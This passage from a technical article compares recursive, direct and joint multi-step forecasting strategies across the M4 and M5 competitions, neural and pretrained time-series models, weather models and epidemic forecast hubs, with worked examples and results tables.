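M4 and M5 are larger and more recent, and their best entries between them used every strategy. Slawek Smyl, then at Uber, won M4 with a joint strategy, combining exponential smoothing with a recurrent neural network that outputs the whole horizon at once. The runner-up, FFORMA, combines nine standard methods, most of which forecast by iterating a one-step model. Their sMAPEs were 11.37 and 11.72, compared with 12.55 for the benchmark, a simple average of three exponential smoothing methods.

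The 3% gap between Smyl's entry and FFORMA could have several causes besides his use of joint rather than recursive forecasting. Smyl's network learned from many series together, while most of FFORMA's methods fit each series alone. His entry also averaged many networks. The ranking alone is not enough to separate the effects of these differences.

Entrants in M5, held in 2020, forecast 28 days of daily sales for 30,490 combinations of product and store across ten Walmart stores. They were also scored on totals such as sales by department or state. The winner was YeonJun In, who co-wrote the paper on averaging direct and recursive forecasts. He trained 220 models made of boosted decision trees, in which each small tree corrects the errors of the ones before it. Half of the models were recursive and half were not. The forecast for each product in each store was the plain average of six models,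 three of each kind. The organisers' account of the entry agrees with his.

The non-recursive half had 110 models, one for each store, one for each category of goods in each store and one for each department in each store. The direct strategy in the strict sense would have needed a separate version of each model for each of the 28 days, or 3,080 models in all. Each of In's models therefore covered all 28 days, using only inputs known on the forecast date.

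Other entries near the top used one strategy alone. The third-placed team averaged 43 recurrent networks that forecast recursively. The fourth-placed entry was largely direct, with 40 tree models, one for each combination of store and week of the horizon. The two had almost identical scores, about 3% worse than In's, although they used different learners and grouped the data differently.

In's victory fits the theory that averaging helps when the errors of the two strategies differ. But averaging six models reduces variance even if they all use the same strategy, and his six were also trained on different groups of products. The final ranking rests on a single 28-day period. Measuring what mixing the strategies added would require comparing his mixture with six recursive models and with six non-recursive ones, all trained on the same groups and tested over many periods.

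## What do neural networks and pretrained forecasting models show?

A neural network that outputs one hour at a time has to run 720 times to forecast the next 720 hours of electricity demand, with each output fed back as an input. Most newer networks group readings into patches, which are blocks of consecutive values handled as a unit. With patches of 32 hours, the recursive strategy takes 23 runs. A network with 720 outputs forecasts all the hours in one run, which is the joint strategy, although papers on neural forecasting usually call it direct.

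### How whole-window output became standard

The Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, uses a mechanism called attention to relate each part of its input to the others. Ma, Mu and colleagues (*To See Far, Look Close*, 2026) credit Informer, a Transformer from 2021, with starting the move to whole-window output in long-horizon forecasting. Many other Transformers followed it.

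Zeng and colleagues then compared these Transformers with networks that map the input window to the output window with a single linear layer. The linear models usually had lower errors. Zeng and colleagues attributed much of the earlier progress on long horizons to predicting the whole output window at once, because the older methods that Transformers had beaten fed their predictions back in as inputs.

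Their comparison didn't test that explanation directly, because the Transformers and the linear models all produced the whole window at once. The models were tested on the same datasets and horizons, but they differed in network type and, in the main comparison, in input length, with the linear models using more history. The results are good evidence that attention was unnecessary on these datasets, but they don't measure how much accuracy whole-window output added. Measuring that requires running the same network with and without it. The ETTm1 test by Green and colleagues did this for only two steps, with a tiny network.

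### Training on short blocks

Ma and colleagues ran a much larger test. They trained eight kinds of network on six datasets, with outputs of 96, 192, 336 or 720 steps, and evaluated each network at all four horizons. For weekly influenza data, the lengths ran from 24 to 60 steps. If the horizon was longer than the output, they fed the predicted block back and ran the network again, which is the RecMO strategy. If it was shorter, they cut off the excess.

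The table gives the MSE of six of the networks when they forecast 720 steps from 720 past values. Those 720 steps cover 30 days in ETTh1, which has hourly readings, and five days in the weather series, which has a reading every ten minutes.

| Network | ETTh1, blocks of 96 | ETTh1, whole window | Weather, blocks of 96 | Weather, whole window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.481 | 0.488 | 0.317 | 0.316 |
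| PatchTST | 0.455 | 0.521 | 0.345 | 0.340 |
| iTransformer | 0.476 | 0.553 | 0.382 | 0.352 |
| TimeMixer | 0.489 | 0.548 | 0.334 | 0.313 |
| SparseTSF | 0.479 | 0.489 | 0.325 | 0.321 |
| TimeEmb | 0.440 | 0.470 | 0.321 | 0.317 |

On ETTh1, forecasting 96 steps at a time and feeding each block back as input gave a lower error than forecasting the whole window at once for all eight networks, by 8% on average. On the weather series, it gave a higher error for every network in the table, by about 3% on average. Somewhat longer blocks did better there. PatchTST with blocks of 192 had an MSE of 0.331, 3% below its whole-window error.

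Ma and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that a single network trained on short blocks beats networks trained separately for each horizon. They report gains of up to 14% and say that matching the output length to the horizon gave the best result in only 23% of cases on ETTh1 and 30% on the weather series. But the matching length is one of four candidates, so it would win about 25% of the time if output length made no difference. They also chose the best block length using the same scores they report, and counted ties as wins for the recursive network. At a horizon of 96, none of the networks feeds its forecasts back as input, so better results from a longer output there are not evidence for recursion.

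The DLinear results show how noisy the comparison is. Each of DLinear's outputs has its own weights, so training on later steps should not affect its forecasts of the first 96 steps. Yet its MSE for those steps on ETTh1 was 0.404 when it had 96 outputs and 0.369 when it had 192. This 9% gap comes from the details of training and is about as large as the average gain from block recursion. The ETTh1 test period is also only four or five months long, enough for four or five non-overlapping 30-day forecasts.

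Ma and colleagues attribute the gains to conflict between near and distant steps during training. They measured the direction in which each part of the window pushes the network's parameters, and found that the nearest 96 steps agreed least with the overall direction and the most distant steps agreed most. This is partly because they divided the window unevenly. The nearest part has 96 of the 720 outputs and the most distant has 384, over half, so the most distant part would have more influence on the overall direction even without conflict. The finding is still consistent with the large bias at early steps that Ben Taieb and Atiya found in joint models.

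Block recursion did worst with short inputs. With 96 past values on the traffic and influenza data, whole-window output sometimes beat it. A network that reads 96 values and outputs 96 takes only its own predictions as input from the second run on. With 720 past values and blocks of 96, the eighth and last run still has 48 real readings among its inputs. Ma and colleagues extended the horizon as far as the data allowed and report that block recursion stayed stable, but at the longest horizons the test contains only one forecast.

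The practical gain is clearer than the gain in accuracy. One trained network can serve every horizon, instead of one network for each.

### Fewer runs do not guarantee smaller errors

Feeding a model's predictions back into it fewer times does not by itself make a forecast more accurate. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Three Roles*, trained a network to predict one patch at a time and then froze it. They added small extra outputs and trained them to copy the network's own recursive forecast of the next seven patches, so that one run produced eight patches. The new version was 5.5 times as fast as the original but only about as accurate, because the extra outputs had learned to reproduce the original's errors.

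They also trained the same extra outputs on the real future instead. The outputs that copied the recursive forecast were closer to it in all 21 runs, but more accurate in only 15. If G is the copy, Q the recursive forecast and y the outcome, then

E(G − y)² = E(G − Q)² + E(Q − y)² + 2E(G − Q)(Q − y).

The middle term is the original's error, which copying can't remove. The last term can be positive or negative, so a copy that matches the original less closely may forecast better.

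Errors can also accumulate in a forecast without feedback. Many networks predict the change from one step to the next, and the forecaster adds up the changes to get the level. *Leaky-integrator reconstruction* (2026) measured this accumulation for six kinds of network on sixteen datasets. The average error at 336 steps was 14 times the one-step error when the networks predicted changes and five times when they predicted levels. The errors of summed changes grew at nearly the same rate as those of a random walk, which suggests that much of the growth was irreducible. The ratios may also exaggerate the difference, because a larger one-step error makes the ratio smaller. The paper proposes keeping only a fraction γ of the running total at each step. If the errors in the changes are independent, this caps the total error at 1/√(1 − γ²) times the error of one step, or 2.3 times when γ = 0.9, as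 in the AR(1).

Recursion works better for some neural models. *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* (2026) forecasts case counts in many places by simulating paths from a network's predicted distribution. In development tests, a direct version was worse at every horizon. The paper also bounds how far the simulated distribution can drift from the true one, and the bound grows with the square root of the horizon rather than exponentially.

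### How pretrained models reach long horizons

Since 2024, companies have released forecasting models pretrained on very large collections of time series. Users apply them to new series without further training, which is called zero-shot forecasting. The best-known models are Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai.

Early versions of several of these families forecast recursively. The first Chronos turned each value into one of a fixed set of tokens and generated a forecast token by token, as a language model generates text. TimesFM generated one patch at a time until its third version came out in August 2026. Jain and Sen (2026) say in *TimesFM-3* that this added delay and computation and let errors accumulate, and that the new version produces the whole horizon in one run. The monitoring company Datadog made the same change to its model, Toto. Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues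 (2026) describe the earlier patch-by-patch method as slow and fragile in *Toto 2.0*.

TimesFM-3 and Toto 2.0 both use contiguous patch masking, a technique from an earlier model, TiRex. In training, the developers hide runs of consecutive patches, and the network learns to predict them from the patches before them. To forecast, the software adds one hidden patch to the history for each patch of the horizon, and the network fills them all in together, so the forecast length is flexible.

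*Timestral* (2026) explains that a patch hidden to create a long-range training example is also missing from the history of every later example in the same series. The Timestral models, from the French company Mistral, instead use separate tokens for history and for forecasts. Forecast tokens can draw on history tokens but not the reverse, so every real value stays available. This roughly doubles the number of tokens in training.

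| Model | One run covers | Longer horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Several patches, up to a fixed maximum | Feeds back blocks |
| Toto 2.0 | The horizon, with stable results up to about 768 steps in synthetic tests | Feeds back the median of each block |
| t0 | 1,024 steps | Feeds back five quantile paths |
| Timestral | 1,024 steps | Feeds back the median of each block |
| TimesFM-3 | The whole horizon | One run |

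Moirai 1.1 also forecasts in one run by default. The common design in 2026 is therefore to predict as many steps jointly as the model allows, then continue recursively in large blocks.

These models mostly output quantiles for each step, which *Chronos-2* (2025) describes as a direct multi-step quantile forecast. This takes less computation than simulating many paths, but the user needs an extra calculation to get an interval for the total over several steps.

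### Running one model in two ways

When a company replaces recursion with joint output, it usually changes much else too. Toto 2.0, for example, also has a new optimizer, training data and output layer. The clearest evidence on the output strategy therefore comes from running one trained model in different ways.

Kim, Lee and Song (2026), in *Dynamic Multi-Step Decoding for Time-Series Foundation Models*, did this with Chronos-2 on fev-bench, a collection of 100 forecasting tasks. They kept the model's parameters fixed and changed only how many 16-step patches it produced per run. They measured error with the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides a forecast's average absolute error by that of a simple seasonal rule on past data. The table gives the change in skill relative to a single run, so −10% means an error about 10% higher.

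| Patches per run | All 100 tasks | 19 tasks with nine or more patches | Long tasks won against a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.1% | −10.7% | 0 of 19 |
| 2 | −1.2% | −4.8% | 4 of 19 |
| 4 | −0.2% | −0.6% | 9 of 19 |

The more often the model used its own output, the worse it did, and the loss grew with the horizon. With four patches per run, the difference from a single run could have been due to chance. In 34 of the 100 tasks the horizon fits in one patch, so the averages over all tasks understate the effect.

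This isolates the effect of how the model is run, but not of how it is trained. Amazon trained Chronos-2 to output several patches at once, so running it patch by patch uses it in a way it was not trained for. Kim and colleagues also fed back a single point forecast, which the model treated as real data. A model trained for recursion might lose less accuracy.

They then tested whether the best number of patches varies from one forecast to the next. Choosing a good schedule after seeing the outcome cut the error on the 19 long tasks by 9%, but part of that gain is luck, because the choice can exploit random errors that no one could predict. A small network trained to choose the schedule in advance cut the error by only 0.7%, and the forecasts took about 100 times as long. Choosing one schedule per task from past data gave no gain. Averaging the forecasts from four schedules raised the error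 by 0.7% to 0.8% on the 66 tasks with more than one patch. Averaging recursive and direct models often works better, but here all the forecasts came from the same parameters, so their errors were probably similar.

Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026), in *t0*, tested a much longer horizon of 3,072 steps on 138 series, including traffic, solar power and electricity use. Their model normally outputs 1,024 steps per run. They compared a single run of three times that length with two recursive methods, one that feeds back the median and one that feeds back five quantile paths. In the quantile method, one path takes the model's 10% quantile at each step, another its 25% quantile, and so on, which carries some uncertainty into the next block.

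In a reference run, the model forecast in three blocks, with real data supplied before each one. Relative to that run, the average error was 1.32 for the single run and 1.31 for the quantile paths. Feeding back the median gave errors about 5% higher than the quantile paths. The quantile paths took 14 times as long as the single run and had lower errors only in the last third of the horizon, by 3%.

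Meyer and colleagues attribute the extra error of about 30% to the rollout. The single run has the same extra error without any feedback, so feedback can't be the reason. The reference forecast uses values that a real forecaster wouldn't have, and most of the gap comes from the ordinary difficulty of forecasting further ahead. When the model received real data before every patch of 32 steps, its error fell to 0.54 of the reference. Forecasters who can update their forecasts as data arrive reduce error far more by doing so than by changing the strategy.

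Results from models trained with different patch sizes agree with the Chronos-2 test, but the comparisons are less controlled. Kim and colleagues note that the first TimesFM paper found better long-horizon accuracy with longer output patches. In *Investigating the effects of the patch size in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), recursive models did best with larger patches as the horizon grew. Larger patches mean fewer feedback steps, but in that experiment they also made the input coarser, so the results don't isolate the effect of feedback.

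### Standings on GIFT-Eval

GIFT-Eval is a widely used public benchmark with 97 tasks from 23 datasets. Its main measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which averages the quantile loss over nine quantiles, so both accuracy and well-sized intervals improve the score. Scores are relative to a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier. Lower scores are better. These are some of the zero-shot models in a September 2026 comparison by Meyer and colleagues.

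| Model | Parameters | CRPS | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 331 million | 0.456 | 0.667 |
| Granite-PatchTST-FM | 385 million | 0.467 | 0.685 |
| t0-beta | 256 million | 0.474 | 0.687 |
| Toto 2.0, largest version | 2.45 billion | 0.476 | 0.696 |
| Chronos-2 | 119 million | 0.485 | 0.698 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 231 million | 0.490 | 0.705 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 11 million | 0.516 | 0.728 |
| Toto 1.0 | 151 million | 0.517 | 0.750 |

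In October, two Timestral models with 209 million and 123 million parameters took the top two places. The full leaderboard is much longer than the table because it includes ensembles and models adjusted to the benchmark's data. *TW3Cast* (2026) counted 129 complete entries on 14 September.

The models that dropped patch-by-patch recursion improved on their predecessors, TimesFM by 7% and Toto by 8%. Those gains also reflect more data and larger networks, so the ranking can't isolate the effect of the output strategy, particularly since most of the leaders now use joint output. Small gaps between leaders also matter little in practice. Rob Hyndman argues in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* that a model with a small lead can be the wrong choice if it takes ten times as long to run or does badly on new data.

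Pretrained models lose some of their advantage at longer horizons. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) groups the GIFT-Eval tasks by horizon and series structure. Averaged over eight structural categories, TimesFM-3's error was 63% of the seasonal naive forecast's at short horizons and 72% at medium ones, and Chronos-2's was 64% and 73%. Khwaja and colleagues list the gap between pretrained models and classical methods at long horizons among the main unsolved problems.

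### Weather

The leading machine-learned models of global weather still rely on recursion, partly because forecasting all horizons jointly would require a very large output. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, represents the atmosphere by 227 values at each of about a million grid points, or roughly 235 million numbers. A joint ten-day forecast at six-hour intervals would contain 40 such maps, or over nine billion numbers. Recursion also suits weather because a full map of the atmosphere contains most of what determines the next one. A one-step weather model is therefore much closer to being correctly specified than a one-lag model of a noisy sensor.

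The longer a model's step, the less often it has to use its own output as input. Huawei's Pangu-Weather, also from 2023, consists of four models with steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and reaches each lead time with as few runs as possible. A seven-day forecast takes seven runs of the 24-hour model, compared with 168 runs of the one-hour model. At five days, its typical error in the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather, was about 30 metres, compared with about 34 metres for the main physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. However, forecasts for neighbouring hours can come from different chains of runs, so they may not join smoothly. For example, the forecast for hour 24 takes one run, while the forecast for hour 23 takes six.

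To reduce the accumulation of errors over GraphCast's six-hour steps, its developers first trained it to predict one step, then trained it on its own rollouts, which they gradually lengthened to 12 steps, or three days. Longer rollouts improved its forecasts at long lead times but worsened them at short ones, as whole-rollout training did for the sensor. GraphCast beat the European Centre's best single forecast on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time (up to ten days).

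Training on long rollouts can also blur the maps, just as it turned an uncertain jump in sales into two half-sized ones. If a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns in three days, training on errors three days ahead rewards the model for forecasting a weaker storm over both. Training on single steps causes less blurring because the storm's path is nearly certain six hours before it arrives.

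Random sampling avoids the blurring. GenCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, forecasts 15 days ahead in 12-hour steps. At each step it refines random noise into one plausible map, then uses that map as input for the next step. Repeating the whole forecast 50 times gives 50 different futures. In about half of them the storm hits the first town with full force, and in the rest it hits the second. The average of all 50 is as blurred as before, but each future is sharp, and together they show that one of the towns will almost certainly need a warning. GenCast beat the European Centre's physical ensemble, which also produces many possible futures, on 97% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. Since July 2025, the European Centre has also run its own sampling model, AIFS ENS, alongside its physical forecasts.

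## What does epidemic forecasting show?

When each case in an epidemic leads to slightly more than one new case, weekly counts rise by a roughly constant percentage. Forecasters therefore often work with the logarithm of the count, which rises by a roughly constant amount each week, called the growth rate. A growth rate of 0.2 means cases rise by about 22% a week. But the growth rate changes as people gain immunity, alter their behaviour or encounter new variants. Each change affects the count in every later week, so forecast errors grow faster than in a random walk.

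Suppose a hospital admits 100 influenza patients this week and the growth rate is 0.2. Each week the growth rate moves up or down by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best forecast assumes that it stays at 0.2. Next week's change in the growth rate is still there in weeks two, three and four, so by week four it has entered the log of admissions four times. The change in week two has entered three times, the one in week three twice and the one in week four once. The error variance at four weeks is

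0.1² × (4² + 3² + 2² + 1²) = 0.30,

so the standard deviation is 0.55, compared with 0.10 at one week.

| Weeks ahead | Standard deviation of log admissions | Forecast | Range of two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 122 | 100 to 149 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 149 | 95 to 233 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 182 | 86 to 385 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 223 | 74 to 666 |

The range widens from a factor of 1.2 on either side of the forecast to a factor of 3 at four weeks. If the growth rate were fixed and the same shocks affected only the weekly count, the factor at four weeks would be only 1.5. The forecaster knows the current growth rate exactly and has the right model, so none of this error is propagated error, and a direct model would make the same error.

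The example can't hold for many weeks. At 20 weeks, the range would extend a factor of about 45,000 either way. Real epidemics run out of people to infect, and people become more careful as hospitals fill, so the growth rate eventually falls.

### Noisy counts

Real forecasters have to estimate the growth rate from counts that also vary for other reasons, such as how many patients doctors test. Suppose each log count contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and growth rates in the training data average zero with the same standard deviation. The forecaster uses only the latest weekly change in log admissions. A rise may mean that the epidemic is growing, which suggests a further rise, or that this week's count was high by chance, which suggests a fall. With these numbers, the two effects cancel exactly in a one-week forecast, so the best coefficient on the latest change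 is zero.

Four weeks ahead, the effects of growth and noise no longer cancel, because growth adds up over four weeks while the noise in the latest count reverses only once. The best coefficient on the latest weekly change is 1, so a rise of 0.3 in the log this week predicts a further rise of 0.3 over the next four. A direct model can estimate this coefficient, but a recursive model with one lag iterates a coefficient of zero and so predicts no change at any horizon. The recursive model's MSE at four weeks is 1.02 on the log scale, against 0.90 for the direct model. Extending the latest weekly change for four more weeks would be much worse than either, with an MSE of 1.98.

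Noisy counts therefore favour direct models over recursive models with few lags. As with the noisy sensor, more lags would remove most of the difference. The problem is largest in small places, because chance alone makes a count that averages 4 vary by about 50%, but one that averages 400 by about 5%.

### Revised data

Health agencies often publish counts before all hospitals have reported. Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle (2026), in *Integrating nowcasts into an ensemble of data-driven forecasting models for SARI hospitalizations*, report that the first release of German admissions for severe acute respiratory infections contains about 75% of the eventual count on average, and that corrections become negligible after three weeks. Kandula, Pei and Shaman (2019), in *Improved forecasts of influenza-associated hospitalization rates with Google Search Trends*, give an example of a larger shortfall,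 in which a US hospitalization rate for adults aged 18 to 49 was first published as 1.1 and eventually revised to 2.4.

An incomplete latest count can reverse the apparent trend. Suppose weekly admissions rise from 100 to 122, but the first release includes only 75% of the 122, or 92. Admissions then seem to be falling by 8% a week. A forecaster who extends that trend predicts about 65 weekly admissions four weeks later, but if the true growth continued there would be about 272.

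A direct model can learn to correct for the missing quarter if its training inputs are counts as the agency first published them and its targets are final counts. A recursive model trained the same way repeats the correction at every step. It learns to multiply the latest count by 4/3, which is right for a first release. But its own prediction is already an estimate of the complete count, and it multiplies that by 4/3 as well. After four steps it has made the correction four times instead of once, and the forecast is 2.4 times too high.

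Forecasters usually correct the recent counts before running a recursive model. This step is called nowcasting when it estimates the current state from partial data. Wolffram and colleagues scale up each incomplete count by the ratio of late to early reports over the previous 15 weeks. They represent the uncertainty in this correction with 39 possible versions of recent history, run the forecasting model from each and pool the results. These forecasts were better than those that discarded the latest count, and only slightly worse than those made from data without any delay. The method needs about 30 weeks of archived releases. A direct model that learns the corrections itself would need archives covering its whole training period, which many agencies don't have.

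Brooks (2020), in *Pancasting*, a Carnegie Mellon University thesis, shows that evaluating influenza forecasts on finalized data makes them look better than they would have been in real time. Because the data are later revised, a rolling-origin test has to use the numbers as they stood on each forecast date.

### Turning points

A model that extends recent growth will miss the peak. Mechanistic models can in principle forecast one, because they represent the cause. The SIRS model that Kandula and colleagues use divides the population into susceptible, infectious and recovered people, who later become susceptible again. If an infectious person would infect R₀ others in a fully susceptible population over D days, cases grow at a daily rate of about

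(R₀ × susceptible share − 1)/D.

With R₀ = 1.5, cases stop growing when the susceptible share of the population falls to two-thirds, so the model can predict a peak while cases are still rising.

However, nobody observes the susceptible share directly, so the forecaster has to infer it from the epidemic so far. Cases grow at a rate of 0.22 a week if the share is 75%, and 0.09 if it is 70%. If the true share is 70% and the forecaster estimates 75%, her four-week forecast is about 1.7 times as high as it should be, even before accounting for further changes in susceptibility in the model. This is a propagated error, because each step of the model passes the wrong state to the next.

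A direct model could learn from past peaks, for example, that rapid growth in late December usually ends within a month. It would need many peaks to do so, but influenza has only one or two a year, and neighbouring states share them. Recursion therefore has the advantage at turning points if the one-step model describes transmission well, and otherwise neither strategy does.

### Scoring a range of quantiles

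Public health agencies collect forecasts from many teams through projects called forecast hubs. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) supports the COVID-19 Forecast Hub and FluSight, its influenza forecasting challenge. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025) describes a European hub that collects forecasts one to four weeks ahead for 26 countries.

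Teams submit a set of quantiles for each date and place. In FluSight there are 23, from the 1% to the 99% quantile. The hubs score them with the weighted interval score (WIS). If the K quantiles are q₁ to q_K, their levels are τ₁ to τ_K and the outcome is y, Wolffram and colleagues write the score as

WIS = (1/K) × the sum over k of 2 × (1{y < qₖ} − τₖ) × (qₖ − y),

where 1{y < qₖ} is 1 if the outcome falls below the quantile and 0 otherwise. Each term is twice the loss used in quantile regression. With only the median, the score equals the absolute error.

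Suppose a forecast has a 10% quantile of 80, a median of 100 and a 90% quantile of 140. If 110 patients arrive, the three terms are 6, 10 and 6, and the WIS is 7.3. If 160 arrive, they are 16, 60 and 36, and the WIS is 37.3. Lower scores are better. A forecaster can't improve her expected score by reporting quantiles she doesn't believe, so the score rewards both accurate medians and intervals of the right width. The score is in the units of the outcome, so large states and peak weeks dominate an average.

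### Deaths from COVID-19

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models that forecast weekly US deaths one to four weeks ahead. The forecasts cover 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021 in 55 places, including every state. The baseline model used the latest week's deaths as its median forecast for every horizon and based its prediction intervals on past weekly changes.

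| Average over all states and weeks | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| WIS of the baseline | 35.8 | 70.1 |
| Models with a lower WIS than the baseline | 11 | 19 |
| Range of their scores | 24.9 to 34.3 | 39.9 to 65.2 |

Errors grew with the horizon for every model, but more models beat the baseline at four weeks than at one. The lowest one-week score was 30% below the baseline's. The lowest four-week score was 60% higher than the lowest one-week score, but 43% below the baseline's score at four weeks. Skill relative to the baseline can improve while accuracy gets worse, because the baseline's errors grow faster.

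In the noisy-count example, the latest change does not help predict the next one, so no model that uses it can beat a forecast of no change one week ahead. Four weeks ahead, using the latest change reduces the MSE by 12%, although the MSE is then seven times as large as at one week. Deaths also follow reported cases by a few weeks, so models that use case data have an advantage over a forecast that only repeats the latest deaths.

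For most models, coverage changed little between one and four weeks. Their intervals widened roughly as fast as their errors, but most were too narrow at every horizon. Only two of the 28 models had 95% intervals with coverage within five percentage points of 95%. One was the hub's ensemble, which combined all eligible forecasts and had 90% coverage. The ensemble also had the best average score of any model, 39% better than the baseline's.

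Averages over the whole period hide forecast errors during the waves. Cramer and colleagues found that models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, and that this bias was larger at four weeks than at one. In the waves they examined in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals covered less than 80% of outcomes. Cramer and colleagues also warn against judging models only at turning points, since this would reward a model that always predicts sudden changes.

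A few teams forecast further ahead. For the two that forecast 20 weeks ahead for all states, the WIS at 20 weeks was 2.9 to 4 times its one-week value. Across teams, accuracy did not clearly differ between 8 and 20 weeks. Errors would be expected to level off like this if growth rates eventually return towards zero. The largest part of the increase came from forecasting too few deaths, so the models had not allowed enough for new waves.

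### Hospital admissions for influenza

FluSight has forecast weekly hospital admissions since the 2021–22 season. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) compared the models with a similar baseline. The table gives each model's WIS relative to that baseline, where lower is better, and the coverage of its 95% intervals in the second season.

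| Model | Relative WIS, 2021–22 | Relative WIS, 2022–23 | Coverage, 1 week | Coverage, 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-TimeSeries (quantile autoregression) | 0.74 | 0.67 | 86% | 87% |
| PSI-DICE (mechanistic) | 0.83 | 0.70 | 88% | 75% |
| MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH (mechanistic) | 1.02 | 0.61 | 81% | 78% |
| UMass-trends_ensemble (simple time-series models) | 0.85 | 0.80 | 91% | 86% |
| FluSight ensemble | 0.82 | 0.77 | 86% | 78% |
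| Baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 | 79% | 70% |

CMU-TimeSeries, from the Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University, uses the direct strategy, predicting quantiles at each horizon from recent observed values. It was the only model to beat the ensemble in both seasons. Its coverage stayed level as the horizon grew, while PSI-DICE's fell by 13 points. One would expect this, since direct intervals don't depend on how a model accumulates uncertainty from step to step. But the comparison covers only a handful of very different models, and the other mechanistic model lost only three points, from a lower start.

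The rankings also changed from year to year. MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH was slightly worse than the baseline in the first season and the best model in the second. Mathis and colleagues could not identify any model characteristic associated with high performance.

Forecasts were worst when admissions changed quickly. Admissions rose from about 1,000 a week nationally in October 2022 to 26,600 in early December. In one week of that season, the ensemble's 95% intervals for one-week-ahead forecasts covered only 29% of state outcomes. Its four-week-ahead intervals covered 15% in their worst week. Only one model kept its coverage above 80% from October to January. It relied on human judgment, and its team submitted too few forecasts to qualify for the main comparison.

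Forecasts were better in two later seasons. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) report the following state-level results for the ensemble, which takes the median of the submitted quantiles. The forecasts cover the current week and the next three.

| Season | WIS, ensemble | WIS, baseline | Coverage of 95% intervals, ensemble | Coverage of 95% intervals, baseline |
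|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 62 | 85 | 81% | 68% |
| 2023–24 | 43 | 57 | 92% | 86% |
| 2024–25 | 75 | 125 | 91% | 78% |

They tested giving more weight to models with good recent scores. The best weighting beat the plain median by 13% in the first season, 6% in the second and 4% in the third. The best weights were based on the previous two weeks in the first and third seasons, but on the previous six weeks in the second. A forecaster would have had to choose the weighting before the season.

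### Running a model forward one week at a time

Many epidemic models are recursive. Kandula and colleagues run 300 copies of the SIRS model from different starting values. Whenever a new weekly rate arrives, a statistical filter shifts every copy towards it and adjusts the unobserved quantities, such as the number of susceptible people. To forecast, the researchers let all the copies run to the end of the season without further corrections. In tests on five influenza seasons, the errors of forecasts one to four weeks ahead stayed about constant through each season, even when influenza was rising. The forecasts improved for every age group and season when the researchers corrected the latest rates and added an estimate for the current week from Google searches.

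This kind of recursion starts from the filter's estimate of the current hidden state, which combines all past observations, rather than from a single noisy count. That removes the misspecification that worsened the one-lag model's forecasts of log admissions. However, a wrong transmission model can fit the past by adjusting hidden values and still forecast badly. The recursion can also fail numerically. Brooks rewrote the SIRS equations in a form more convenient for regression, and the new version matched the original for some time before its errors grew faster than exponentially.

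Brooks and colleagues at the Delphi group developed a recursive method that does not model transmission. For each week of the season, it estimates the distribution of the change from the week before, giving more weight to past situations that resemble the current one. To forecast, it draws one change at random, adds it to the latest value, and treats the result as an observation when drawing the next change. It repeats this step until the end of the season, and runs the whole simulation many times. Each run produces a complete path, so the forecaster can read off the height and date of its peak.

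The method avoids the plug-in bias of recursive forecasts because it feeds back random draws instead of averages. It can also use a different one-step model for each calendar week, and so learn that influenza tends to grow in December and decline in March. It still treats each simulated value as a real observation, which Brooks describes as a simplification made for computational reasons.

The main alternative in the thesis forecasts the whole season at once. It takes the smoothed curve of a past season, randomly changes its height, peak week and speed, and gives more weight to curves that fit the current season so far. No prediction becomes an input, so this is closer to the joint strategy. Its distributions were narrower than those from the week-by-week methods, and it more often gave almost no probability to what happened. Because it draws on only about 15 past seasons, the next one may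 not resemble any of them. A combination of several methods matched or beat the best single method overall, as the hub ensembles usually do.

Some models can be run forward without simulation. Wolffram and colleagues use three models, one of which predicts next week's admissions as a seasonal constant plus a seasonal multiple of a weighted average of recent weeks. This prediction is linear in past counts, so feeding back the predicted mean introduces no plug-in bias, and formulas give the mean and variance at each horizon. The other two models are boosted decision trees and a neural network. All three beat simple baselines, and their 95% intervals for total admissions mostly covered 90% to 95% of outcomes up to four weeks ahead. An average of the three scored best. None of them handled the unusual double peak of the 2023–24 season well.

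### ARIMA and the logarithm

ARIMA models, which are also recursive, remain common in epidemic forecasting. In *A single autoregressive integrated moving average with exogenous variable outperforms ensembles*, Felix, Rohani and Drake (2026) compared 29 versions on influenza admissions in 48 US states from 2022 to 2024. The versions differed in whether they used the logarithm of admissions, whether they included other information such as temperature or admissions in neighbouring states, and whether they combined many models or used one chosen automatically. The benchmarks were an ordinary automatic ARIMA model and the FluSight baseline.

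Taking logarithms improved the forecasts most. The national average of admissions was the most useful extra information, and combining models typically didn't help. The best version was a single automatically chosen model that used logarithms and the national average. It appears to be the University of Georgia's auto_AVG_LB, one of about three dozen national forecasts in CDC's plots for February 2026 (CDC, 2026).

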